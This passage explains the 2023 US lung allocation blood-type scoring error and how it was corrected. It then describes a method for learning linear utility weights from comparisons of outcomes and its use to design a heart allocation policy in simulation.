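This curve stays low for most of its length and rises steeply near the end, where a candidate can accept almost no donors. Candidates with many antibodies can reach that end, but blood type can't take anyone past the middle, because even type O candidates can accept half of all donors. With *x* at 0.5, the rating is about 0.091, and multiplying by 5 gives 0.455 points. So a type O candidate's entire advantage over a type AB candidate was less than half a point, even though blood type had a stated weight of 5 points, in a score where urgency alone could provide 25.

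In the first three months under the new rule, type O patients received 276 transplants, down from 308 in the three months before, while transplants increased for every other blood type. Their share of all transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 percent, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. The proportion of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 percent. By the time they got a transplant, type O patients had also waited longer than others and needed it more urgently.

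SRTR staff then investigated why the prediction had been wrong and found an error in the simulation, which had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Many of the extra type O transplants it predicted could therefore never have taken place. The real allocation system screened out incompatible donors, so the error affected the forecast but not the safety of individual offers.

The error mattered so much because the committee had chosen the rule by its predicted results. Members wanted fair access for type O patients and had asked whether more points were necessary to achieve it, but the simulation was wrong about this. People who compare outcomes still need someone to predict them, and a single mistake in the simulator can mislead everyone who relies on it.

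The effect of such an error depends on what people are shown. The committee chose between rules by comparing their forecast results, so the error directly influenced its choice. If people compare hypothetical results, as in the heart study, such an error can distort the policy but not the preferences they state.

### Keeping the goal and changing the points

The committee noticed the problem in July 2023, when it received the first monitoring report that listed transplants by blood type. The system was awarding points as written, so checking the points would not have revealed the problem. The committee could see the failure because it had stated what the points were supposed to achieve and had arranged to measure that. It might have found out anyway, since transplant programs were also reporting growing numbers of type O patients waiting.

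The committee still wanted more transplants for type O candidates, and it looked for a better way to achieve this without losing the expected reduction in waiting list deaths or greatly increasing travel. The MIT team ran new predictions with an older version of the simulator, adjusted to correct the blood type problem. As a second check, SRTR reordered recent lists of candidates under each proposed scale.

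Raising the weight on blood type turned out to be a worse solution than changing the rating scale. Committee leaders reviewed 11 scales and kept the weight at 5 in all of them. The one they chose first divides each blood type's *x* by the value for type O, so that type O reaches 1, the top of the scale. It then applies a gentler curve:

rating = (25ˣ − 1) / 24

| Blood type | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
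|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

The points for blood type O rose to 11 times their earlier level while the official weight stayed the same, so the list of weights did not show the change.

The committee also used predicted results to choose between scales. A straight-line scale would have given type O the same 5 points, but type B 3.8 and type A 1.4. SRTR predicted a median travel distance of 467 nautical miles for the straight-line scale, compared with 409 for the curved one and 359 under the existing rule. The extra travel was a reason to prefer the curved scale.

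OPTN shortened the public comment period to two weeks. Its board approved the change on September 22, 2023, and it took effect five days later. Over the next three months, lung-only transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6 percent, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. Median travel distance reached 417 nautical miles, more than double the 193 under the old rule.

HRSA's notice on the new rule's first 18 months reports that the death rate on the waiting list fell after the rule began, while survival six months after a transplant stayed the same. These are comparisons over time, so other changes in the period could have contributed.

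### Who gained from the correction

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) examined the correction in more detail in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*. They compared about 2,800 adult candidates from the six and a half months before the correction with a similar number from the same period after it, adjusting for differences in urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. All the researchers work at SRTR, where the original error occurred.

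The transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29 percent (uncertainty range 13 to 47 percent), while rates for the other blood types didn't change significantly. Type O candidates still had the lowest rate, which went from 40 to 52 percent of the pre-correction rate for comparable type A candidates. Lyden and colleagues point out that the score was never designed to equalize transplant rates, because urgency and survival together can provide ten times as many points as blood type.

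They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had been in place from the start. They held the total number of transplants constant, since changing the points doesn't create more donors.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | about the same | no change |

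The number of deaths, which includes patients who became too sick for a transplant, was almost identical at 104.5 with the original points and 104.6 with the corrected ones, although the method did not require them to match. Lyden and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It assumes that differences between the two periods came from the new points and not from changes in the donors, whose blood types and heights shifted somewhat over time. The effect on type O transplants looked essentially the same when they used only the first four months of each period.

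If these estimates are right, the benefit of the correction was almost entirely greater fairness between blood types. An outcome profile that listed only total transplants and total deaths would look the same under the original and corrected points. To see the change as worthwhile, people would also need to see the results for each blood type and think the gap between them matters.

The September 2023 correction also unintentionally narrowed the gap between taller candidates and shorter ones, who tend to get lungs more slowly, even though the points for height stayed the same. A candidate 175 centimeters tall had been getting transplants at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 centimeters tall, and the ratio fell to 1.42. Lyden and colleagues note that changing one attribute in a composite score alters the influence of all the others, sometimes in unexpected ways. Someone who gives height a weight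 of 5 percent therefore can't know how much that will help shorter patients until the rest of the score is settled.

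## How can a utility function be learned from comparisons of outcomes?

The lung committee could choose its weights without assigning a number to how much it valued each result, but a computer searching for a policy needs those numbers. Zilberstein and colleagues developed a method for learning them from a series of comparisons. The series has to be long enough to give accurate weights but short enough for people to finish.

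### Why assume that utility is linear?

A person's utility function could have almost any shape. A designer would assume at least that it is *monotone*, which means that improving one result and leaving the others alone never lowers the utility. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this assumption is too weak when there are many results. In the worst case, the information that two people with arbitrary monotone utilities must give to identify the profile with the highest total utility grows exponentially with the number of results.

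The proof is easiest to follow with four results and only those profiles whose four squared scores sum to 1. Each of two people has a private list of pairs of results, such as life-years and travel, and is satisfied only if both results in at least one listed pair score at least 0.707. Because 0.707 squared is 0.5, a profile that reaches this level on two results must score zero on the other two. It can therefore satisfy both people only if that pair is on both lists. Checking whether two lists share an item is a standard problem in computer science, and the communication it takes is proportional to the number of items that could be on the lists.

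The proof uses groups containing half of the results. There are six such groups (pairs) for four results, 20 for six, 184,756 for 20 and about 10²⁹ for 100. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of results, and so does the number of questions, because each comparison has only three possible answers and therefore provides less than 1.6 bits of information.

This is a good reason to assume some structure, but it doesn't favor linear utility over other structures. The people in the proof are unusual because they care only about whether certain results reach a threshold. Also, 20 groups wouldn't be much of an obstacle in the heart study, which has six results. The main practical advantage of linear utility is that it has few unknowns, since six weights that sum to 1 leave only five numbers to learn.

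### Narrowing down the weights

Suppose there are only two results, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. Zilberstein and colleagues build their questions from profiles whose squared values sum to 1, so the profiles lie on a quarter circle. None of these profiles beats another on both results, which means every question involves a trade-off.

A respondent who prefers (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) reveals that

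0.8*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) > 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), so *w* > 0.5

If the same respondent also prefers (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0), then

0.8*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) > *w*, so *w* < 0.75

Two answers have narrowed the weight on the first result to between 0.5 and 0.75. A good next question compares two outcomes that someone with a weight of about 0.62 would value equally, because either answer would remove roughly half of the remaining range. Comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (0, 1) would not narrow the range further, because everyone with a weight above 0.25 prefers (0.6, 0.8).

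With three results, the possible weights fill a triangle, and each answer cuts off part of it along a straight line. With six results, they fill a five-dimensional shape, and each answer cuts it along a flat boundary called a *cutting plane*. In more dimensions, the middle of the shape is less obvious, and there are many directions to cut it in.

### Cutting through the center

In the first part of the method, the *analytic center cutting plane method*, the middle is the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. In the example, the boundaries are at 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the analytic center is about 0.617. This is slightly below the midpoint of 0.625 because 1 is closer to the midpoint than 0 is.

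The program then builds two profiles that would tie if the center were the person's true weights. Here they could be (0.92, 0.39) and (0.76, 0.65). With more results, many pairs would tie, and the program picks one that tests the weights in the direction where they are most uncertain.

The heart question with waiting-list survival of 53.5 and 67.4 percent fits this pattern. On the study's scales, option A is roughly (0.28, 0.07, 0.62, 0.71, 0.10, 0.15) and option B is (0.32, 0.35, 0.59, 0.62, 0.11, 0.20). Each option's squared values sum to about 1, and the two options are 0.3 apart, the separation the researchers set. The options differ by far the most in survival, so the question mainly tests how much the respondent would give up for higher survival.

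These questions are efficient because the program can't predict the answers, but on its current estimate they are also the hardest for the respondent. People are more likely to misjudge two options they value almost equally, so Zilberstein and colleagues leave a margin of 0.01 around each cut to keep a slight mistake from excluding the true weights. When a respondent says that two options are too close to call, the program keeps only the narrow band of weights under which the options are nearly equal in value.

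After each answer, the program measures the largest distance between any two of the remaining sets of weights. If that distance is at most 0.05, any set it picks must be within 0.05 of the true weights, because the true weights are among those remaining. The score of any profile in the question set is then also off by at most 0.05. This guarantee depends on the person having linear preferences and answering correctly to within the margin. Nobody can say in advance how many questions the program will need to reach it.

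The program can also stall. Suppose the remaining weights fill a square with sides of length 1, and each of the next ten cuts halves its width without changing its height. The area falls to less than a thousandth of what it was, but the top and bottom are still one unit apart.

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) explains why this can happen with a similar method from market research. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, and the method doesn't control the distance from its center to the farthest remaining weights. Wei, Liu and Xu say the method still works very well in practice.

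Their alternative makes the cuts in each round at right angles to one another. With *N* results, a round has *N* − 1 questions, and the radius of the ball needed to enclose the remaining weights shrinks to at most √(1 − 1/(*N* − 1)) of its previous value. For six results, each round of five questions shrinks the radius to at most about 89 percent of its previous value. Starting from all possible weights, the error is guaranteed to fall below 0.05 within 165 questions, a worst-case figure that assumes people never make mistakes. Wei and colleagues point out that committing to a full round of cuts may make each question less useful on average.

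### Sieving the candidates

Zilberstein and colleagues get their own guarantee by searching for the person's favorite profile instead of cutting up the space of weights. When the squares of the numbers in every profile must sum to 1, the favorite profile of a person with linear utility is proportional to their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. For example, someone with weights of 4/7 and 3/7 likes (0.8, 0.6) best.

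The program begins with a *finite cover*, a list of candidate profiles spaced closely enough that one is always near the respondent's favorite. For six results and an allowed error of 0.05, the list has millions of entries. The program selects a small random sample, asks the respondent to rank it by comparing two profiles at a time, and makes the top profile the current leader. It then eliminates every candidate that the ranking already shows to be no better than the leader.

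Suppose the respondent ranks (0.8, 0.6) first, (0.6, 0.8) second and (1, 0) third. Preferring (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0) means accepting a loss of 0.4 on the first result for a gain of 0.8 on the second. Moving from a candidate the respondent has never seen, (0.96, 0.28), to the top-ranked (0.8, 0.6) means losing 0.16 on the first result and gaining 0.32 on the second. This is the same trade at 40 percent of the size, so a person with linear utility must also favor it. The program can therefore eliminate (0.96, 0.28) without asking about it. Someone whose preferences aren't linear might accept the large trade and refuse the small one, but the program would not detect this because it skips the second comparison.

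The procedure comes from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025), which is about finding the best of many possible combinations when a computer can learn only which of two is better. The paper proves that a round of sieving eliminates at least half of the candidates on average if the sample is large enough.

The required sample size depends on a number *k*, the *conic dimension*. It is the length of the longest possible ranking in which no profile's comparison with the top one follows from the ranking of those above it. If *N* candidates remain, the program puts each one in the sample with probability 2*k*/*N*. Now go through all the candidates in order of preference. Each one that survives would have lengthened a ranking of this kind if it had been in the sample, and the ranking can't have more than *k* profiles. This gives

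expected survivors × 2*k*/*N* ≤ *k*, so expected survivors ≤ *N*/2

Halving is fast, but ranking a sample takes many questions. Sorting 16 profiles by merging sorted lists takes up to 49 comparisons. If each round removed exactly half of a million candidates, reaching the last 16 or so would take 16 rounds and up to 784 questions. In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, sieving needed far fewer questions, but still more than 100 for high accuracy.

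### The hybrid algorithm

Their final algorithm uses cutting planes first and sieving only if necessary. In the study with real respondents, it went through these steps:

1. The program asks up to 30 questions with the analytic center method. If the remaining weights are close enough together, it stops and returns the center.
2. Otherwise, it sets up the cover of candidate profiles and picks as leader the one closest in direction to the center.
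3. It eliminates every candidate that cannot beat the leader under any weights consistent with the answers so far.
4. It draws a random sample, adds the leader and asks the respondent to rank them through comparisons. The top profile becomes the new leader.
5. It eliminates candidates that the ranking shows to be no better than the leader, along with those that could not beat the leader under any weights consistent with both the ranking and the earlier cuts.
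6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until only a small number of candidates remain, then finds the best of them through direct comparisons.

Step 3 shows why starting with cuts helps. In the example with two results, two answers narrowed the first weight to between 0.5 and 0.75. If the leader is the favorite of someone with a weight of 0.617, about 40 percent of the profiles on the quarter circle can't beat it under any weight in that range, so the program can discard them before it asks for a ranking.

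If utility is linear and all answers are correct, the final weights are within the allowed error, ε, of the true ones. Zilberstein and colleagues measure the error after rescaling both sets of weights so that their squares sum to 1. With two results and an ε of 0.05, a true weight of 0.6 would be estimated at between about 0.57 and 0.63.

For *d* results, the expected number of questions is at most proportional to

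*d*² × log²(1/ε) × log(*d* log(1/ε))

plus the fixed number of questions in the cutting phase. Adding the cuts cannot make this worst-case limit on sieving any worse, because they only remove more candidates.

Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that learns linear weights from these comparisons and never exceeds the allowed error must ask a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to *d* × log(1/ε). An algorithm that asks *Q* questions with three possible answers can receive at most 3^*Q* different sets of answers, and it needs a different one for each set of weights it has to distinguish. With five free weights, halving the allowed error multiplies the number of distinguishable sets of weights by about 2⁵, or 32. This raises the minimum number of questions by about three, since 3³ is 27.

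The upper limit for the hybrid therefore grows faster than the minimum. Going from 6 results to 12 roughly doubles the minimum but more than quadruples the limit on sieving. Neither formula gives the number of questions a real person would need, because both leave out a constant factor.

The proofs also assume exact answers, and mistakes can spread through the inferences in step 5. In the earlier example, the program scaled a trade down to 40 percent, which also shrank any error in that answer. Other inferences multiply answers by large numbers and magnify small mistakes. In the study, the researchers capped the total of these multipliers at 4. If the program wrongly removes a candidate under this rule, that candidate can be better than the leader by at most four times the error in a single answer, plus a small tolerance.

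However, the cap can also reduce the number of candidates that the program eliminates in each round, so Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem's limit on the number of questions no longer automatically applies. The version they used with people tolerated mistakes better than the one in the theorem, but without a guarantee of how soon it would finish.

### How the methods compared in simulations

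Before recruiting anyone, Zilberstein and colleagues tested several methods on simulated respondents, using six results. For each level of accuracy, they tested every method on the same 20 randomly generated sets of weights and allowed it up to 250 questions.

One of the methods asked random questions and processed the answers in the same way as the analytic center method. It failed to reach the required accuracy within 250 questions, while the analytic center method took no more than about 50. The two methods differed only in their questions, so the gap came from the choice of questions. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives an extreme example of poorly chosen questions. If one option in every pair is better on all results, people give the same answers whatever their weights, so even unlimited questions reveal nothing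 about them.

Another method was *minimax regret*, which Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields had applied to auctions in 2004. For each outcome, it calculates the most utility a designer could lose by choosing that outcome, given the weights the person might still have. It recommends the outcome with the smallest such loss and uses questions to reduce that loss further. Zilberstein and colleagues adapted the method to learn weights by measuring regret over all profiles whose squared entries sum to 1. On that set, regret equals half the squared distance between the estimated and true weights, so an error of 0.05 corresponds to a regret of 0.00125.

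The strongest competing method was one by Ge and colleagues, which Zilberstein and colleagues call *attribute-wise binary search*. It works on one free weight at a time, using each question to halve the range of possible values until the range is small enough. Five halvings shrink a range of 1 to about 0.03, so five free weights would take about 25 questions if every halving were exact. The number of questions grows in proportion to *d* × log(*d*/ε), which is close to the theoretical minimum.

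Without noise, the hybrid needed fewer questions than cutting planes alone, sieving alone or minimax regret, and almost the same number as binary search. These results alone would give little reason to choose the hybrid over binary search, which is simpler and has a better guarantee.

The difference appeared when the simulated respondents made mistakes. The researchers added a random amount between −δ and δ to one option's utility before each choice. For example, a respondent whose true weight on the first of two results is 0.65 has a utility of 0.735 for (0.92, 0.39) and 0.722 for (0.76, 0.65), a difference of 0.013. This respondent always chooses correctly if δ is 0.01, but chooses wrongly more than 40 percent of the time if δ is 0.1.

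Binary search lost the most accuracy as δ increased, because one wrong answer makes it permanently discard the half of the range that contains the true weight. The hybrid had 30 percent less error than binary search in the noisy tests, which was a major reason the researchers used it in their study.

But even the hybrid was far from accurate at the highest noise level (δ = 0.1), where Zilberstein and colleagues report that its error stayed below 0.35. With two results, an error of 0.35 could turn a true weight of 0.6 into anything from 0.42 to 0.81, leaving it unclear which result the person valued more. The random noise in these tests was also equally likely to favor either option. Real respondents might err consistently in one direction, for instance by paying most attention to the first row of a table.

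Ge and colleagues describe a separate version of their method for noisy answers, which repeats each question many times and uses the majority answer. The near-optimal number of questions that Zilberstein and colleagues cite applies to the version without repetition. If they also used that version in the noisy tests, part of the hybrid's advantage came from being compared with a method that wasn't designed for noise.

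Asking people the same question repeatedly would be difficult in any case. The number of repeats needed grows with 1/(*p* − 0.5)², where *p* is the chance of a correct answer to a close question. If people are right 56 percent of the time, that factor is about 280. They would also remember their previous answers, so taking the majority might only confirm the original mistake.

### Hypothetical profiles and feasible ones

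Zilberstein and colleagues asked about hypothetical profiles because they wanted weights that would remain useful when the set of achievable results changed. That set changes with patients, donor supply, medical practice and the kinds of policy that designers consider.

Suppose only two policies are available today, with results of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). If a respondent prefers (0.8, 0.6), that one answer is enough to choose a policy with zero regret, although the respondent's weight on the first result could be anything above 0.5. A year later, a third policy with results of (1, 0) becomes possible. The respondent would prefer it if their weight is above 0.75 but not if it is 0.7, so the designers have to ask again. If they had used hypothetical profiles to establish that the weight was between 0.67 and 0.73, they could reject the new policy without another survey.

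Hypothetical profiles also let the program place each cut where it will be most informative. A short list of real policies allows only a few cuts, and most of them may fall where the answer is already known.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to make sense of the options in questions invented this way. The heart study's tables are readable, but they often describe outcomes unlike those of the actual transplant system. In the researchers' simulations of heart allocation, one-year survival without a transplant was between 87.3 and 87.6 percent under every policy they tested, compared with 53.5 and 67.4 percent in the sample question. Between 45 and 50 percent of candidates got a transplant within a year, compared with 75 to 77 percent in the question.

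The study's survival scale runs from 50 to 100 percent, so the difference between 87.3 and 87.6 percent is 0.006 of the full range. Even with a weight of 0.5 on survival, this would change a policy's score by only 0.003. Respondents therefore had to think about a trade-off that hardly arises among these policies. Their answers would become more useful if a new kind of policy could affect survival more.

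A more serious concern is that preferences may not carry over from one setting to another. Someone might care overwhelmingly about preventing deaths when nearly half of the patients are dying, but give more weight to fairness when most survive. Fixed weights can't represent this change, so the program would learn that person's weights for a crisis and apply them to ordinary conditions.

Designers can make the questions somewhat more realistic. Wei and colleagues note that if utility is linear, adding the same amounts to both options doesn't change the cut. For example, comparing (5, 3, 4) with (4, 4, 4) gives the same information as comparing (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) with (6.3, 5.8, 6.1). The round numbers make the choice easier, but the others may describe real products better. Similarly, the heart question could use survival rates of 78.5 and 92.4 percent instead of 53.5 and 67.4.

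This brings the levels closer to reality, but the gap between the options is still almost 14 percentage points. Shrinking all the differences in the question proportionally, until the survival gap is 0.3 points, would also leave the cut unchanged. But few people could choose between options that similar, and their answers would be mostly noise, so large differences make a preference easier to measure even though they are unrealistic.

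Designers who consider realism more important can run the sieving procedure on a list of outcomes from simulated policies. Cohen-Addad and colleagues allowed comparisons only between feasible solutions, so their proof covers such lists. Respondents would see only outcomes that a policy could be expected to produce, and the procedure would find the best profile on the list, or one close to it. It would not necessarily reveal the weights, so the designers might have to ask respondents again when the list changed.

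## What happened when outcome preferences were used to design a heart allocation policy?

Zilberstein and colleagues used their hybrid algorithm to learn how 26 people weighted their priorities for heart allocation, averaged the weights, and trained a policy to score well on that average. In simulations based on 2019 records, the policy scored far higher than the current US rule, but a simple rule that didn't use the survey scored nearly as high as the policy.

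### Six results on a screen

The researchers chose the results for the survey with clinical experts and from earlier work on heart allocation.

| Result | What it measures | Scale in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | Years a recipient is predicted to live with the heart, minus the years predicted without it, averaged over donor hearts | 5 to 22 years |
| Waiting-list survival | Share of candidates without a transplant who are alive a year after joining the list | 50 to 100% |
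| Transplant rate | Share of candidates who get a heart within a year | 40 to 100% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | The rate for candidates from places that score 80 or more on an index of economic distress | 20 to 80% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | The rate for candidates with type O blood, or with antibodies that rule out more than half of donors | 20 to 80% |
| Travel | Average miles from donor to recipient | 0 to 1,000 miles |

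Each screen showed two options side by side, with yearly totals under the percentages and a third column for the differences. Respondents could explain their choice in writing.

The totals made the percentages more concrete, but the death totals appear to be too high. In the sample question described earlier, one option's survival rate of 53.5 percent was shown as 2,324 deaths a year, which is 46.5 percent of about 5,000 candidates. But 3,857 of those candidates would get a heart within a year, and by the study's definition, the survival rate covers only the other 1,140 or so, which would mean about 530 deaths. By the same calculation, the other option's 1,632 deaths would be about 400. Respondents who went by the totals saw a difference of 692 deaths rather than about 130, which could have led them to give survival more weight than they otherwise would have.

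### Who answered

The researchers shared the survey with members of academic communities, which they do not name. Of the 48 people who started, 22 left before the program had learned their weights, after 8.3 questions on average. The researchers removed them from the study and do not report why they left. If these people left because they found the trade-offs confusing or objectionable, the results exclude the people for whom the format worked worst.

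The 26 respondents who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions each, with a range from 17 to 74. Fourteen had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The published demographics do not show whether any of them were transplant patients, relatives of donors or clinicians. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centers, but this is no reason to think the respondents' views resemble those of people at the centers.

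### Predicting ten more answers

After determining a person's weights, the program tested them with ten more randomly generated questions. The weights predicted 75.8 percent of the answers when "too close to call" was counted as a claim that the options were exactly equal, which the formula almost never predicts. Excluding those answers, accuracy was 80.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

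Accuracy varied between people, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. But with only ten questions per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the variation is weak evidence that a linear formula suits some people better than others.

The researchers also used a more lenient standard that counted a prediction as wrong only if it favored the rejected option by more than 0.1. Accuracy rose to 93.6 percent, again excluding ties. The weights therefore seem reliable when one outcome is much better than another by the person's own standards. But 0.1 is a wide margin, since the two best realistic policies in the simulations were only 0.011 apart.

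Thirteen respondents had explained at least one choice, and Zilberstein and colleagues used these explanations to look for preferences that a linear formula would miss. They gave three language models each person's earlier answers and explanations and had them predict that person's ten test answers. The best model, GPT-6 Luna, got 73.1 percent right. Its accuracy rose to 79.2 percent when it was also given the formula's weights and prediction and advised to overrule the formula if the explanations contradicted it. The formula alone reached 82.3 percent for the same people.

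With 130 test questions, the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 percent is only four answers, too few to show that the formula is better. The result does suggest that the explanations contained little that these models could use to predict better than the formula. A more direct test of linearity would be to fit formulas with thresholds or diminishing returns to the same answers and check whether they predict better.

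### Averaging 26 sets of weights

The table shows the average weights, which sum to 1. A weight means little without the range it applies to, so the last column uses the survey's scales to convert the weights into exchange rates.

| Result | Average weight | Standard deviation | Change worth as much as one more life-year per heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
| Waiting-list survival | 0.28 | 0.20 | About 4 points |
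| Transplant rate | 0.12 | 0.09 | About 11 points |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | About 15 points |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 | About 13 points |
| Travel | 0.04 | 0.04 | About 540 miles |

With 26 respondents, the averages for life-years and survival each have a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. Another group of the same size from the same communities could easily put survival first.

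The averages also hide disagreement. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation is larger than the average, which can happen only if a few people gave them far more weight than most did. For example, three people giving these patients a weight of 0.55 and the other 23 giving them 0.04 would produce similar figures, although nobody would have chosen the average of 0.10.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged respondents' weights because, when utilities are linear, the average of everyone's utilities equals the utility calculated from the average weights. The policy that scores highest on the average weights therefore gives respondents the highest average utility. Averaging also preserves accuracy, since if each person's estimated weights are within 0.05 of their true weights, the average estimate is within 0.05 of the true average.

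But "highest average utility" assumes that one person's units are comparable with another's, and choices between outcomes can't show whether one person cares more than another overall. Designers therefore have to choose a common scale, and scales that represent each person's choices equally well can produce different averages. Suppose one respondent values two results equally and another cares only about the first. If each person's weights must sum to 1, the first result gets 0.75 of the average weight. If the squares of each person's weights must sum to 1, as in the study's appendix, the first result gets about 0.71 after the averages are rescaled to sum to 1.

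Designers may also want something other than the highest average. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues studied how to combine people's trade-offs in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (2015) and *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (2016). Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that future work could adapt those rules. Taking medians limits the influence of extreme answers, but median exchange rates can contradict one another, as in this invented example.

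| | Life-years worth one death avoided | Miles worth one life-year | Miles worth one death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Second person | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Third person | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Median | 20 | 20 | 800 |

Each person's trade-offs are consistent with one another, but the median trade-offs are not. The medians value a death at 20 life-years, a life-year at 20 miles, and a death at 800 miles, but the first two imply that a death is worth 400 miles. No set of weights produces all three medians, so designers need a further rule to choose weights that come close.

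### Training a policy to imitate hindsight

The average weights measure how good a set of results is, but they don't determine who should get the next heart. To work that out, the researchers adapted a method from *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), by Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues. It starts with a past period for which every donor and every change in the waiting list is known. A program finds the best assignment of hearts to patients over the whole period, and a neural network then learns to make the same choices without information about the future.

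For each heart, the network sees the compatible candidates and the one that the program picked with hindsight. It gives each candidate a score:

score = predicted life-years gained − potential

The potential is the correction for later matches described earlier for kidney exchange. In the heart study, it also accounts for the other five results.

Training turns the scores into probabilities. With scores *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the probability of choosing the first candidate is

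exp(*q*₁) / (exp(*q*₁) + … + exp(*q*ₙ))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the hindsight program picked the second candidate, training changes the potentials to raise that candidate's probability above 24 percent. After training, the policy offers each heart to the candidate with the highest score.

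The network therefore learns from choices between patients, as the designers of decision-level surveys do. But these choices come from a program that has a stated goal and full information about later events, so nobody has to guess what assumptions about the consequences lay behind them.

The researchers trained the network on data from January to March 2019 and tested it on the remaining nine months. In their simulator, patients joined the list, got sicker, left or died as they had in the records. Transplants were allowed only between adults with compatible blood types, and the recipient had to be within 1,000 nautical miles of the donor.

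### The simulated results

Zilberstein and colleagues compared their policy with the current US rule and with a greedy rule, which gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years. They also calculated the best allocation possible with full knowledge of the future. A policy's competitive ratio is its utility divided by the utility of that allocation. The figures are monthly averages.

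| Result | Current rule | Greedy rule | Optimized policy | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
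| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimized policy does better than the current rule on every outcome except distance, which rises by 121 miles, or 20 percent. At the exchange rate in the earlier table, that increase is as bad as losing about a fifth of a life-year per heart, while the policy gains more than five life-years per heart. A person whose other priorities matched the average would prefer the current rule only if they put more than half of their weight on distance. If the predictions are right, designers hardly need a survey to choose between these two policies.

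Applying the average weights to the survey's scales reproduces all four utilities and shows that about 90 percent of the optimized policy's advantage over the current rule comes from life-years. The current rule's 4.53 life-years is below the bottom of the survey's scale, so respondents never compared outcomes with a gain that small.

Comparing the optimized policy with the greedy rule is more informative about the survey, because the greedy rule is based only on life-years. The optimized policy yields 0.11 fewer life-years per heart and lowers the overall transplant rate by 0.3 points, but it raises the rate by 5.4 points for people from disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points for patients who are hard to match. Someone who cares about fairness might consider this trade-off well worth it, although it adds only 0.011 to the utility.

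Some of that difference may come from planning ahead rather than from the respondents' priorities, since the greedy rule optimizes each heart's allocation separately. A policy trained the same way to maximize only life-years would be a better comparison. The method's original paper reported such a policy, which achieved 95 percent of the highest possible life-years, but the heart study doesn't measure how well one performs on the respondents' utility.

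Travel accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining gap between the optimized policy and an allocation made with full knowledge, even though travel has the smallest weight. If it is known in advance which hearts are coming, patients can wait for a suitable one nearby, which cuts the average distance to 322 miles.

The competitive ratios also depend on where the scales start. If the survival scale started at 80 percent instead of 50, with each percentage point worth as much as before, every policy would lose 0.168 points of utility. Nobody's preference between two outcomes would change, but the ratios would fall from 0.66, 0.92 and 0.95 to about 0.47, 0.88 and 0.92. One measure that avoids this problem is the share of the utility gap between the current rule and a policy with full knowledge that each policy closes. The greedy rule closes about 77 percent of that gap and the optimized policy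 about 84 percent.

### A large weight on a result that barely changes

Respondents gave waiting-list survival the second-largest weight, but it changes their utility by less than 0.002 because it is almost the same under all the simulated policies. Travel has one-seventh of that weight but changes their utility by up to 0.017, about ten times as much, because average distances range from 322 to 745 miles across the policies.

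The survey questions involved much larger differences, as in the sample question, so a weight of 0.28 shows how much people would give up for large improvements in survival when a third or more of untransplanted candidates die within a year. It doesn't mean that survival accounts for 28 percent of the difference between real policies, or that concern about deaths shaped the final policy to that extent. The four columns would rank in the same order even if survival had no weight.

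Other parts of the sample question were closer to the simulations. Its options offered 9.7 and 10.4 life-years per heart, similar to the results of the three policies that aim for life-years, and its transplant rates for disadvantaged communities were realistic. But in the question, only about 26 percent of hard-to-match patients got a heart, compared with 56 to 60 percent in the simulations. Someone might well give these patients less weight after learning that most of them already get hearts.

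The survival figures are also surprising because the current rule, which puts urgent patients first to prevent deaths on the waiting list, does no better on survival than the greedy rule. The choice of recipient may make little difference to the overall rate when there are far too few hearts. Or the simulator may be poor at predicting who would have died without the transplant they got in real life. Designers would need to know which is true before telling the public that putting urgent patients first saves hardly any lives.

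### What the scores can't settle

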